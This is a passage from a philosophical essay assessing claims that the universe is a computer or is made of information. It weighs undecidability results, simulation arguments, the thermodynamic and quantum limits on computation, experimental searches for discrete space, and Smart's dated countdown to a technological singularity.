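The example does show that approximating a continuous system is different from being a digital one. Suppose a computer stores exactly 53 binary digits of θ. After 53 doublings it has used them all, θ is 0, and x stays at 0 forever. From almost every starting point, the continuous system never settles down or repeats itself. A computer that stores more digits still gets stuck, only later. However many steps we choose in advance, some digital imitation is good enough for that many, but none stays good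 enough forever. Being able to model the weather on a computer as accurately as we like would therefore not show that the weather is digital.

For some purposes the lost digits don't matter. A climate model can be right about how rainy Aprils are and wrong about whether it rains on a particular day. Chalmers's emulated brain doesn't have to be exact either.

### Waves and infinite materials

The logistic map's later values are computable if its starting point is. The equation for waves in three dimensions is a more troubling case. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that a wave can start in a shape that a program can calculate to any accuracy and later have a shape that no program can calculate.

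The reason is that waves can focus. Suppose a wave starts at rest, with height f(r) at distance r from a central point, and travels at speed 1. At time t, its height at the centre is

f(t) + t f′(t)

where f′ is the slope of f. Now, a program may be able to calculate a curve while no program can calculate its slope, because the curve can have ripples that are too low to matter to its height but are still steep. When the wave focuses, the slopes become heights, and nobody can calculate those.

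The result is an exception to the claim that computable initial conditions always lead to computable outcomes. But it requires a perfectly continuous medium with ripples at every scale, however small, and air and water are made of atoms. It also depends on how we measure error. Pour-El and Richards later showed that the solution is computable if we use the wave's energy instead of its height at each point.

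A second theorem is about the spectral gap of a material, which in quantum physics is the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. The gap determines much of how the material behaves when it is very cold. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can decide, for every material, whether it has a gap.

They consider a square grid of particles that grows without limit, in which each particle interacts only with its nearest neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. For every whole number n, they construct a version of the grid that has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, and no gap if it runs forever. A method for detecting gaps would therefore solve the halting problem.

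The construction relies on the fact that the lowest-energy state of a line of particles can encode the whole history of a computation. A non-repeating pattern of tiles divides the grid into squares of many sizes, and the same program runs along one edge of each square for as long as the space allows. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. The number of such squares grows with the area of the grid, so the total added energy grows too.

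The theorem concerns an infinite grid, however, and every piece of material has a finite number of atoms. For a finite grid, a computer could in principle calculate the gap as accurately as we like. But it can't always extrapolate from smaller grids to larger ones. Cubitt and colleagues describe grids that seem to have no gap as they get larger, until at some size a gap suddenly appears. No program can calculate that size in general. This is a problem for physicists, who often study small samples to learn about large ones, but a program that simulated the large sample itself would still give the correct gap.

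The proof also relies on constructing a material that behaves like a computer. No computer can answer certain questions about what computers will do, so none can answer the corresponding questions about the material. The halting problem doesn't prevent one computer from simulating another, so these unanswerable questions are no reason to conclude that a computer can't simulate the material.

Cubitt and colleagues admitted that their models were highly artificial and that they didn't know whether small changes would spoil the result. Physicists later proved a similar theorem for chains of particles, and it is now known that a small change can spoil that result. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add an energy penalty ε to the particles that mark the boundaries between segments of the chain. However small ε is, whether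 the chain has a spectral gap becomes decidable.

This happens because the original construction lowers the chain's energy when it divides into segments, and the reduction shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. Apart from a constant factor, a segment of length w lowers the energy by at most 2 to the power −2ʷ, which for ten particles is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Any fixed energy penalty soon outweighs that. One then has to check only chains up to a certain length, which is a finite task. The question remains open for the two-dimensional grid, where Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that anything so simple would work because the tiling is much more rigid.

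### Expensive and impossible simulations

In 2017 newspapers reported that physicists had proved we don't live in a computer simulation. The reports were about work by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on quantum Monte Carlo, which estimates a material's properties by randomly sampling its possible configurations. The method gives each configuration a weight and treats it as a probability. But for many materials some weights are negative or complex numbers, which can't be probabilities. The samples' contributions then nearly cancel, and a reliable estimate may need impractically many samples. Physicists call this the sign problem.

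Sometimes describing the same material differently removes the negative or complex weights. Ringel and Kovrizhin (2017), in *Quantized gravitational responses and the sign problem*, argue that no local change of description can remove them for certain materials. One example is a fractional quantum Hall system in which disturbances travel around the edge in only one direction. If all the weights were positive or zero, each disturbance would have a matching one travelling the other way along the same edge, which this system lacks.

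Ringel and Kovrizhin's result is about one method and one kind of remedy. They say explicitly that they do not address non-local remedies, and they never mention the idea that we live in a simulation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson corrected the newspapers in *Because you asked*. He thought the work was a serious contribution to understanding the sign problem, but that four separate difficulties, each fatal, kept it from supporting the conclusion in the headlines.

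The most important point for the simulation claim is that a computation can be impractical without being impossible. According to *On the computational complexity of curing non-stoquastic Hamiltonians*, the sign problem can slow the method down until it is practically useless, though a slow method still gives an answer eventually. Another approach is to write down the full quantum state instead of sampling, which for n particles with two states each takes 2ⁿ numbers. Forty particles need about a trillion numbers, which is feasible. Three hundred need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, roughly as many as Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. Nobody will ever build a computer that large out of ordinary parts, but a Turing machine could hold that many numbers because its tape is unlimited.

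The computing resources required matter a great deal to anyone who wants to forecast a date for a singularity. If human thought depended on large quantum states in the brain, an ordinary computer might never emulate it in practice, and engineers would need a quantum computer or some other kind of machine.

A similar worry concerns fermions, the family of particles that includes electrons. Physicists often simulate fields by putting them on a grid, but for fermions the grid produces extra particles that don't exist in nature. In *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, Aaronson answers that this is almost certainly not a fundamental obstacle. Physicists have long known ways of dealing with the extra particles, although nobody has proved that any of them always works.

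### An argument from Gödel

A recent attempt to refute the simulation claim relies on logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms that can express ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a machine could list, leaves some true statements unproved. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply this to quantum gravity, the theory that physicists hope will explain space and time. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

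1. A computational theory of quantum gravity would be a consistent system of axioms that can express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in its language have no proof in the system.
3. Some of these statements are physical facts, for example about the microscopic states of black holes.
4. A simulation can reproduce only the facts that its system can prove.
5. So no simulation can reproduce the whole universe.

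They conclude that the universe is "definitely not a simulation" and that a complete theory would need "non-algorithmic understanding".

Premise 4 is wrong. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a reply by an independent author, explains why with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton by the mathematician John Conway. Each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and whether it will be alive at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are alive. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. If premise 4 were true, no computer could therefore run the game, but a laptop can, because it only has to apply the rule to each cell and never has to prove anything about the pattern's future.

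Repairing the argument would require showing that nature solves an undecidable problem in getting from one moment to the next. Redden notes that nobody has found a physical process that does this. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted in Skeptophilia, objects that we have never measured a provably uncomputable quantity, so the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Her objection applies to premise 3. The unprovable statements Gödel constructed are about whole numbers, and Faizal and colleagues give no reason to think that the state of a black hole corresponds to such a statement. They also cite the undecidability of the spectral gap as evidence, but that result applies only to an infinite material.

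They also misinterpret Gregory Chaitin's theorem that a system can't prove that any particular string of digits has a complexity above a certain limit. They take it to imply that a system can't settle any statement above a certain complexity. But if N is a random number with as many digits as you like, the statement "N = N" is about as complex as N, and its proof takes one line.

None of this proves that the universe is computable. Whitworth is right that a law of physics with uncomputable results would still refute the simulation claim.

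### Laws that compare whole histories

In *The Universe is not a Computer*, the physicist Ken Wharton (2012) objects to picturing the universe as a machine that takes its present state as input and produces the next state as output, as Lloyd and others do. The other critics mostly take this picture for granted. Wharton calls it the Newtonian schema, Smolin's term, and thinks it confuses how people solve problems with how the world works.

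His alternative is the Lagrangian schema. Its oldest example is Fermat's principle, that light going from one point to another takes the quickest path. Both points are inputs, and the light's starting angle is an output. The principle compares entire paths rather than moving the light along step by step.

We can treat the stone from the first section in the same way. Suppose we know that it is 20 metres up at the start and on the ground two seconds later. For any history that connects these two events, we can calculate a quantity called the action, which for each kilogram of stone is

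S = ∫ (½v² − gh) dt

where v is the speed, h the height and g the gravitational acceleration. If the stone came down at a steady 10 metres per second, S would be −100. For the real fall, in which the stone starts at rest and speeds up, it is about −133. No other history between the same two events gives a lower value.

Wharton argues that the two schemas are not equivalent, even though one can derive the ordinary laws of motion from the principle of least action. They take different inputs and give different outputs, and some simple Lagrangian models have no step-by-step counterpart. He also argues that quantum theory fits the Lagrangian schema better. For example, the uncertainty principle says that we can't know both where a particle is and how fast it is moving. This is hard to reconcile with a universe that calculates its future from a complete initial state, but a Lagrangian method such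 as Fermat's principle doesn't need the initial angle of the light.

These are interesting suggestions more than results. Wharton wrote that work on a complete theory of this kind had barely begun, and in *Quantum States as Ordinary Information* (2014) he described the case for it as "mostly big-picture arguments". *Yet another time about time* (2015) objects that he considers only conventional computing and ignores the physicist Richard Feynman's wider sense of computing, which led to quantum computers. This seems unfair, because Wharton asks whether the universe is a quantum computer and answers no. A quantum computer, like a conventional one, starts with an input and changes it step by step.

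Wharton's objection does not refute the simulation claim. A computer can solve a problem with a fixed beginning and end by guessing a whole history and repeatedly improving it. Wharton objects that an exact answer would take infinitely many rounds, but the simulation claim requires only that the computer can reach any accuracy we choose. The process claim is harder to defend, because the computer would go back and forth over the stone's two seconds many times, and nothing in the stone's fall corresponds to those rounds.

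### Why a simulable storm need not compute

If the simulation claim were true without exception, then for any storm, some program could reproduce every gust for as long as we like. Chalmers doesn't need a claim this strong, because his argument concerns only brains, which are neither infinite nor perfectly continuous. Even so strong a claim would not show that the storm itself processes information, as Smart's argument requires.

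For the simulation claim to be true of the storm, the program's output must match what instruments in the storm would record. This match requires the storm to have winds and pressures, but does not require it to compute as the program does. Whether the storm also computes depends on what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation, and no account of implementation counts something as a computer merely because a program can predict it.

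Zenil accepts part of this. He warns that a computable nature would not make the universe a Turing machine, and says the same of the brain. But he also thinks that because computable models describe so much of the world, much of what nature does is computation. That doesn't follow, because a computable model can describe a process accurately even if the process isn't a computation, just as a tide table can be accurate even though the sea doesn't work from a table.

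## Physical measurement: limits, heat and the search for a discrete universe

Every computer is a physical object, so physics limits how little heat it can give off, how much information it can hold and how fast it can run. The formulas for these limits contain constants of nature and quantities such as temperature and energy, but do not depend on whether the computer is made of silicon or neurons, so they apply to every possible computer. Some people take this as a sign that information is a basic part of the physical world.

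### Heat, memory and speed

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a billion billion bits at this price would cost about three thousandths of a joule.

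We can see where the heat comes from by using a gas of one molecule as a memory. A partition divides a box in half, and the memory holds a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, we have to get the molecule into the left half wherever it starts. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, describes a simple way to do this. Take out the partition, so that the molecule wanders through the whole box, and then slowly push a piston in from the right until it reaches the middle. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, with an average pressure of kT/V when the volume left to it is V. Halving the volume against this pressure takes

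∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

of work, and the molecule passes this energy to its surroundings as heat.

Erasure in this strict sense requires that the same procedure work for a 0 and for a 1, and that no trace of the old value remain anywhere. A computer that copies a bit elsewhere before clearing it has only moved the information. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, so it never has to erase anything. Landauer's principle therefore applies only to erasing information, not to computation in general. Real computers make errors, though, and have to erase information to correct them.

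The limit on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. In 1981 he argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant (1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and c is the speed of light. He reasoned from black holes. An object that falls into a black hole takes its entropy with it, while the hole's own entropy grows with its surface area. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, dropping it into a hole would hardly enlarge the hole, and total entropy would fall. The second law of thermodynamics forbids that.

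For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only black holes reach the limit, storing about 10⁶⁹ bits per square metre of surface. Aaronson explains in PBS's *Is Information Fundamental?* that a hard drive storing information any more densely would collapse into a black hole.

The limit on speed depends on energy. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system needs at least

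t = πħ / 2E

to change into a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first one. E is the system's average energy above the lowest it can have. Take an atomic nucleus that acts as a tiny magnet, pointing up for 0 and down for 1. Let "up" be an equal combination of two states with energies 0 and 2E, so that the average is E. Each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy, so the two drift out of step by 2E/ħ radians per second. When they are half a cycle apart, which is π radians, the nucleus points down. This takes exactly πħ/2E seconds.

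A system can therefore go through at most 2E/πħ such changes per second. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a one-kilogram computer that he called the ultimate laptop:

E = mc² ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules

2E/πħ ≈ (2 × 9.0 × 10¹⁶) / (3.14 × 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Dividing the energy among more parts doesn't raise the total, because each part slows down in proportion.

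Nobody is likely to build this laptop. It would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would consist of radiation at more than half a billion degrees and hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter that stores a bit on every nucleus and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

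### Counting the universe's operations

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, extended the calculation to everything whose light has had time to reach us. He took the density of matter, ρ, to be about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and the age of the universe, t, to be about ten billion years, and he ignored factors smaller than about ten. Light has travelled a distance ct in that time, so the matter within reach has an energy of about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

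ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

The same matter could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. By comparison, he estimated that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Lloyd interpreted these numbers in three ways. They are upper limits on what any computer inside the universe could have done by now. They are also lower limits on the size of a quantum computer that could simulate the whole universe. If the universe is itself computing, they give the size of its computation. He acknowledged that the third interpretation is more controversial.

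It is the only one of the three that concerns the process claim, and it depends on assuming that claim. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system's energy limits how many times per second it can change. To get from that limit to a number of operations performed, Lloyd had to count every sufficiently large change of state as an operation. By this definition, a one-kilogram stone performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, and so does a one-kilogram laptop, whether it is on or off, because nearly all of the energy is in the mass. We could similarly count each swing of a branch in the wind as the tick of a clock and total the ticks since trees evolved, but this would not show that trees are clocks.

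The number may be too high even as a count of changes. A system with one definite energy, however large, never changes in a way that a measurement could detect. Its quantum state only acquires a phase, but Lloyd's definition counts such phases. He wrote that we need to know more about information and fundamental physics before deciding whether the definition is reasonable for the universe as a whole.

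### Matter that people can program

Lloyd replies that physical systems can do more than change, because people can program them. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, Lloyd (2013) points out that laptops are parts of the universe, so the laws of physics evidently allow parts of it to be universal computers, leaving aside the question of unlimited memory. Almost any interaction between particles can serve as a logical operation, so this doesn't require special materials. On Edge, he described molecules in which each nucleus stores one bit. When he and his colleagues flip a bit with an electromagnetic field, the flip takes the shortest time physics allows.

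This is good evidence that matter *can* compute, but not that it already does, just as sand can be made into chips but isn't yet a computer. Lloyd seems to recognize this. He told Edge that he had "not proved" that the universe is a digital computer, and that a system can evolve in time by sitting there "like a lump", which we might not call computation. Vlatko Vedral, a physicist at Oxford, told PBS that he likes the image of the universe as a quantum computer, but that we cannot program the rest of the universe as we program a laptop. If a computer must be programmable, most of the universe is at best a potential computer.

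Lloyd also argues that a computing universe would explain why there is so much complexity. If monkeys hit ten number keys at random, the chance that they type the first million digits of π is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If they instead type 0s and 1s into a computer that runs whatever they type, and a program of 1,000 bits can calculate these digits, the chance that they type that program is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, which is still tiny but far higher. In general, random programs are much more likely to produce intricate patterns than random typing is. According to Lloyd, quantum fluctuations supply the random programs and the universe runs them.

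This gives the process claim something to explain, which most arguments for it do not. But the explanation needs only the facts that simple laws can have complicated results and that quantum events are random, and standard physics already includes both. Lloyd also says that no observation could distinguish a giant quantum computer from our universe, so none could favour his description over the standard one.

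### Measuring the price of a bit

Landauer's limit is easier to test. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, floating in water, as a one-bit memory. They switched a laser's focus rapidly between two neighbouring points, and the bead tended to stay at one or the other. The left point stood for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the bead could cross between the points, moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards one side, and turned the laser up again. They filmed the bead to calculate how much heat it passed to the water.

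Fast erasures produced several times the minimum heat. As Bérut and colleagues slowed the procedure to cycles lasting tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there, though a single run could produce less. Imperfect erasure has a lower minimum, so they accounted for the runs in which the bead ended up on the wrong side.

In 2014 Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer repeated the test more precisely. They watched a smaller particle and kept adjusting electric forces on it to imitate the two resting places. Very slow erasures took an average of about 0.71 kT of energy, close to Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. When they moved the particle in a similar way without erasing anything, the energy needed approached zero, so the extra energy was due to the erasing. In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested tiny magnets, which are closer to the memories in real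 computers, and got a result consistent with the limit within two standard deviations.

These experiments measured only the heat from the memory itself. A ten-milliwatt laser that runs for 40 seconds emits 0.4 joules, which is more than 10²⁰ times the heat from erasing one bit. A major question in the dispute about Landauer's principle is whether to count the energy used by the rest of the apparatus.

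### Norton and the defenders

People who consider information a basic physical quantity often point to a shared formula. Physicists calculate the entropy of a gas as −k Σ p ln p, where each p is the probability of one of its states. Apart from the constant k and the choice of logarithm, this is Shannon's measure of information. Norton (2026), in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, argues that the match is a coincidence. The formula measures how spread out any probability distribution is, much as an average measures where its middle lies, and neither is specific to one subject.

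He points out that the probabilities for a gas describe a molecule that keeps moving through all its possible positions, whereas those for a one-molecule memory describe our ignorance of which side of the partition the molecule is trapped on. The memory works only if the molecule stays on that side. This argument is convincing against anyone who relies on the formula alone, but Landauer's defenders also have proofs.

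Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, explains one that James Ladyman and colleagues published in 2007. For a memory with two values it goes roughly like this:

1. Start with the memory cleared and a one-molecule gas spread through a box.
2. Insert a partition, and set the memory to 0 or 1 depending on which side the molecule is on.
3. Use the memory's value to choose which way to let the gas expand. The gas takes in kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings and does that much work.
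4. Clear the memory. Everything is now as it was at the start.
5. By the second law, a cycle like this cannot turn heat into work on average.
6. So clearing the memory must give back at least kT ln 2 of heat.

Norton objects to assumptions like the one in step 3. The energy of a single molecule fluctuates by about 1.2 kT, which is more than the 0.69 kT of heat it is supposed to take in. At this scale, any process that goes forward can also go backward by chance. To make a step 20 times as likely to complete as to slip back, we have to create k ln 20, or about 3k, of entropy. This is more than four times Landauer's minimum, and it covers only one of many steps. Norton concludes that the entropy created to suppress fluctuations makes Landauer's limit irrelevant.

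Myrvold replies with a proof that does not ignore fluctuations or assume processes without waste. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the average amounts of entropy that a procedure creates when it clears a 0 and a 1, then

e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) ≤ 1

δ₁ and δ₂ can both equal k ln 2, since ½ + ½ = 1. If we reduce δ₁ to 0.1k, δ₂ must be at least 2.35k. Because the limit applies to averages, large fluctuations in single runs don't violate it. Myrvold also argues that if we change the conditions slowly enough, the average can come as close to the minimum as we like.

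The two philosophers agree more than their tone suggests. Norton calculates the same minimum from mechanics. The laws of motion never merge two microscopic states into one, so the cleared state must have room for every microscopic state that started as a 0 and every one that started as a 1. That is twice as much room, which means k ln 2 more entropy.

Myrvold and Norton disagree about whether anyone can get close to the minimum, and the answer depends on what we count. Myrvold treats the positions of walls and the strengths of fields as external settings, and doesn't count whatever controls them. Norton counts the whole machine. The bead experiment is consistent with both positions, since the heat from the bead approached the minimum while the laser used vastly more energy. Myrvold's approach seems more useful for designing a memory, because one large, steady control could in principle serve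 billions of bits at once, so it might use little energy per bit. But Norton is right that we have to include the apparatus to know how much entropy the whole process creates.

Norton also denies that our knowledge affects the energy required. If we are 90 per cent sure that a bit is 0, information theory implies a minimum of 0.33 kT instead of 0.69 kT, but Norton knows of no procedure that achieves this for a box with equal halves. His formula gives an average of 0.33 kT if the partition divides the box nine to one and the molecule is in the larger part 90 per cent of the time. The reduction then comes from the position of the partition, and it would be the same if nobody knew the odds.

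None of this supports the substance claim. Norton and Myrvold derive Landauer's minimum from the ordinary mechanics of matter, without supposing that matter consists of information. If Landauer is right, every memory is a physical thing that obeys the laws of heat, which hardly anyone would deny. Aaronson told PBS that whether the universe is made of information strikes him as "a contentless question", because we can imagine a universe without matter or energy but not one without information.

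### Looking for a grid

Some versions of the process claim make predictions. If the universe is a cellular automaton, as Zuse proposed, space should consist of cells that respond only to their neighbours.

Quantum experiments already count against the simplest version of the assumption. In one game, two players far apart each receive a 0 or a 1 at random and answer with a 0 or a 1. They win if their answers match, except that when both receive a 1 their answers must differ. They can't communicate during the game. Whatever plan they agree on beforehand, they win at most 75 per cent of the time. If they base their answers on measurements of entangled particles, whose properties are linked in a way that only quantum mechanics allows, they can win about 85 per cent of the time. Experiments equivalent to this game have repeatedly beaten the 75 per cent limit.

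The cells of a classical automaton are in the same position as players with a plan, since distant cells can't influence each other in time. Lloyd therefore concludes that the universe is not a classical cellular automaton. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft avoids this conclusion by proposing that the automaton also determines which measurements the experimenters choose, so the questions are never really random. Most physicists find this hard to accept, because enough hidden coordination could explain away almost any experiment. According to Lloyd, a *quantum* cellular automaton is consistent with everything physicists have observed.

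If space were a grid, its spacing might still have measurable effects. In 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage asked what we would see if our universe were a simulation on a cubic grid, like the grids on which physicists simulate quarks. Because a cube does not look the same from every direction, the energy of a fast particle with momentum p would depend on its direction. On the simplest grid, with spacing b, the square of the energy is lower than its usual value by a fraction (pb/ħ)²/12 along an edge of the cubes, but only by (pb/ħ)²/36 along a line between opposite corners of a cube. The effect is largest for particles with the most momentum, so Beane and colleagues proposed looking for a cubic pattern in the directions of the most energetic cosmic rays.

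They also derived a limit from the energies of cosmic rays, which become extremely rare above about 10²⁰ electronvolts. A grid could cause such a cutoff, because it can't carry waves shorter than twice its spacing, though collisions with radiation left over from the Big Bang could also explain it. The rays that reach us imply that any grid of this kind has a spacing below about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. That is still about a hundred million times the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where many physicists expect the usual idea of space to fail.

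Light from distant explosions can test smaller scales. In some theories of discrete space, higher-energy light travels slightly more slowly, by a fraction roughly equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy (1.2 × 10¹⁹ billion electronvolts). In 2009 the Fermi space telescope team reported on a gamma-ray burst whose light had travelled for about seven billion years. Slowing of this strength would have delayed one of the burst's photons, which had an energy of 31 billion electronvolts, by about a second, but it arrived less than a second after the burst began. In 2024 physicists at LHAASO, an observatory in China, used a brighter burst to show that any such slowing must be at least ten times weaker.

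These limits exclude only some kinds of discreteness. If the slowing depended on the square of the energy ratio, the 31-billion-electronvolt particle would have been only about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds late, which nobody could detect. In other theories, space-time consists of randomly scattered points, which have no preferred direction and need not slow light at all.

The Holometer at Fermilab, near Chicago, tested an idea related to Bekenstein's limit. The physicist Craig Hogan suggested that if a region can hold only a limited amount of information, positions in it can't be perfectly sharp, and everything should jitter slightly sideways. Over 40 metres the jitter would be roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about a hundredth of the width of a proton. The Holometer had two instruments side by side, each comparing laser beams travelling along two 40-metre arms. Vibrations and electrical noise would mostly differ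 between the instruments, but jitter in space itself would affect both in the same way. In 2015 the team reported finding no such jitter and ruling out Hogan's original model. They later rebuilt the instruments to look for a twisting kind of jitter and did not find that either.

### The energy bill for a simulated Earth

In 2025, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza instead asked how much energy it would take to simulate our universe. For the Earth, he used Bekenstein's limit to estimate the information and Landauer's limit to estimate the energy. The Earth's mass and radius give a maximum of about 10⁷⁵ bits. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space today, Landauer's minimum is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. The total is about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, the energy in the mass of more than a hundred thousand Suns. Vazza found that simulating the whole visible universe would take far more energy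 than it contains. He also considered a coarser simulation of the Earth, with just enough detail to match observations of high-energy neutrinos, and found that its requirements were still astronomical. He concluded that no universe with our physics could simulate ours.

The estimate for the Earth is probably much too high. Bekenstein's limit is the most information that any object of the Earth's size and mass could hold, and only a black hole holds that much. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms. At ten bits per atom, erasing a full description of it once would take about 3 × 10²⁸ joules, about what the Sun gives off in a little over a minute. Running the simulation would take many steps, and an ordinary computer would need far more memory to keep track of entanglement, but a computer of Bennett's kind could avoid most of the erasure.

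Vazza's argument concerns Whitworth's calculated universe, in which an outside machine produces our universe. The argument doesn't affect the process claim, which requires no such machine and so no extra energy.

### What a grid would mean

The table gives the consequences for each of the five claims if physicists found a grid, and if they went on finding none.

| Claim | If physicists found a grid | If they kept finding none |
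|---|---|---|
| Description | No change | No change |
| Simulation | More likely, especially if each cell has finitely many states | No change, because a computer can approximate continuous space |
| Process | More likely if the cells also follow a rule like an automaton's | Less likely for versions that need a grid |
| Substance | Little change, because the cells could consist of anything | Little change |
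| Purpose | No change | No change |

Finding a grid would not be enough to show that space computes. The atoms in a grain of salt form a regular grid, and each responds to its neighbours, but by the stricter accounts of implementation the grain is not a computer. A defender would also have to find the rule that the cells of space follow and argue that following it counts as computing. Failing to find a grid is weak evidence against the process claim as a whole, because a defender can always suppose that the cells are smaller or that the universe is an analogue computer, although each such adjustment makes the claim less predictive.

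### Can computation escape these limits?

The limits on speed and memory conflict directly with Smart's idea that computation escapes every limit by moving to a new material. A computer made of neutrons, light or something nobody has discovered would still have a certain energy and size, and these limit how fast it can run and how much it can store. Landauer's limit is easier to avoid, since a computer that can run backwards needs to erase very little.

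Exponential growth would reach such limits within centuries. If a one-kilogram computer performs 10¹³ operations per second today and doubles its speed every two years, it would reach the limit for ordinary matter, 10⁴⁰, in about 180 years and the limit for any matter, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, in about 250. Using all of the roughly 10⁵³ kilograms of matter in the visible universe, and ignoring the speed of light, would add only about another 350 years. In his Edge talk, Lloyd got the same total of about 600 years for the end of Moore's law.

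The limits also cast doubt on Smart's prediction that computing will end up in something like a black hole. Lloyd calculated that his ultimate laptop, if compressed into a black hole, would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because its energy would be the same. Its memory would shrink from about 10³¹ bits to about 4 × 10¹⁶, or roughly five thousand terabytes. It would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most about 10³² operations, and we could read the answer only if the radiation from the hole carries information out. Signals would have less far to travel, which helps with calculations in which each step depends on the one before, but not with those that can be split among many parts. A heavier hole would do better, since doubling the mass gives four times the memory and eight times the lifetime. Still, a denser computer is not always better, so the physics of computing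 gives civilizations no general reason to keep shrinking their machines until they become black holes.

These limits do not rule out a technological singularity. Kurzweil estimated that all human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. A kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform a hundred trillion times as many operations, though engineers may never come close to that.

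## Historical trends: whether information processing is a direction or purpose of the universe

The purpose claim is that information processing is what physical structures are for, or the direction in which the universe develops. Finding a grid in space would not test this claim, which people usually defend with history. They list great events from the early universe to the computer, notice that the gaps between events get shorter, and conclude that the universe is heading towards something. This argument requires two inferences, from a list of events to a trend and from the trend to a purpose, and either can fail without the other.

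### Smart's shrinking periods

According to Chou's notes on Smart's 2003 talk at Stanford, Smart divided history since 1390 into periods, each ten years shorter than the one before. The last column of the table, which is not Smart's, shows how long the periods would be if each were ten-elevenths as long as the one before.

| Period | Smart's label | Length in years | Length under the other rule |
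|---|---|---|---|
| 1390–1500 | Final pre-scientific revolution | 110 | 110 |
| 1500–1600 | First scientific revolution | 100 | 100 |
| 1600–1690 | Second scientific revolution | 90 | 91 |
| 1690–1770 | Third scientific revolution | 80 | 83 |
| 1770–1840 | First industrial revolution | 70 | 75 |
| 1840–1900 | Second industrial revolution | 60 | 68 |
| 1900–1950 | Third industrial revolution | 50 | 62 |
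| 1950–1990 | First computer revolution | 40 | 56 |
| 1990–2020 | Second computer revolution | 30 | 51 |
| 2020–2040 | First symbiotic revolution | 20 | 47 |
| 2040–2050 | Second symbiotic revolution | 10 | 42 |

Smart's lengths add up to 660 years, from 1390 to 2050. He then added ten years of "multiple autonomy revolutions", which put the technological singularity at about 2060.

The date 2050 doesn't depend on the events. If there are n periods, each d years shorter than the one before, and the last one is d years long, their total length is

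d × n(n + 1) / 2

With d = 10 and n = 11, the total is 660 years. We could replace the scientific and industrial revolutions with unrelated events, and the list would still end in 2050. The end date depends on the choice to make the first period 110 years long and each later one ten years shorter, not on what happened in those periods.

The early periods fit the other rule just as well. Under that rule, the second scientific revolution ends less than a year later than in Smart's list, and nobody can date the end of a scientific revolution that precisely. But the lengths in the last column never reach zero, and they add up to 110 ÷ (1 − 10/11) = 1,210 years, so the countdown would end in 2600. The two rules diverge in later periods. Smart's first computer revolution ends in 1990, while the other rule would extend it to about 2035, and the choice between these dates depends largely on what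 one calls a revolution.

Smart's examples fit his periods loosely. The notes list the mathematician Nicole Oresme under the first period, but he died in 1382, eight years before it begins. Newton's *Principia*, listed under the period that starts in 1690, came out in 1687.

The notes also list longer ages, the last five of which are 380, 180, 70, 30 and 10 years long. These ages combine the same periods in groups of different sizes, which makes them seem to shrink much faster. The Scientific Age contains four periods, the Industrial Age three, the Information and Symbiotic Ages two each, and the Autonomy Age only the final ten years. (Chou dated the Scientific Age from 1500, but it is 380 years long only if we count from 1390.) Grouping the periods in pairs would give ages of 210, 170, 130, 90, 50 and 20 years.

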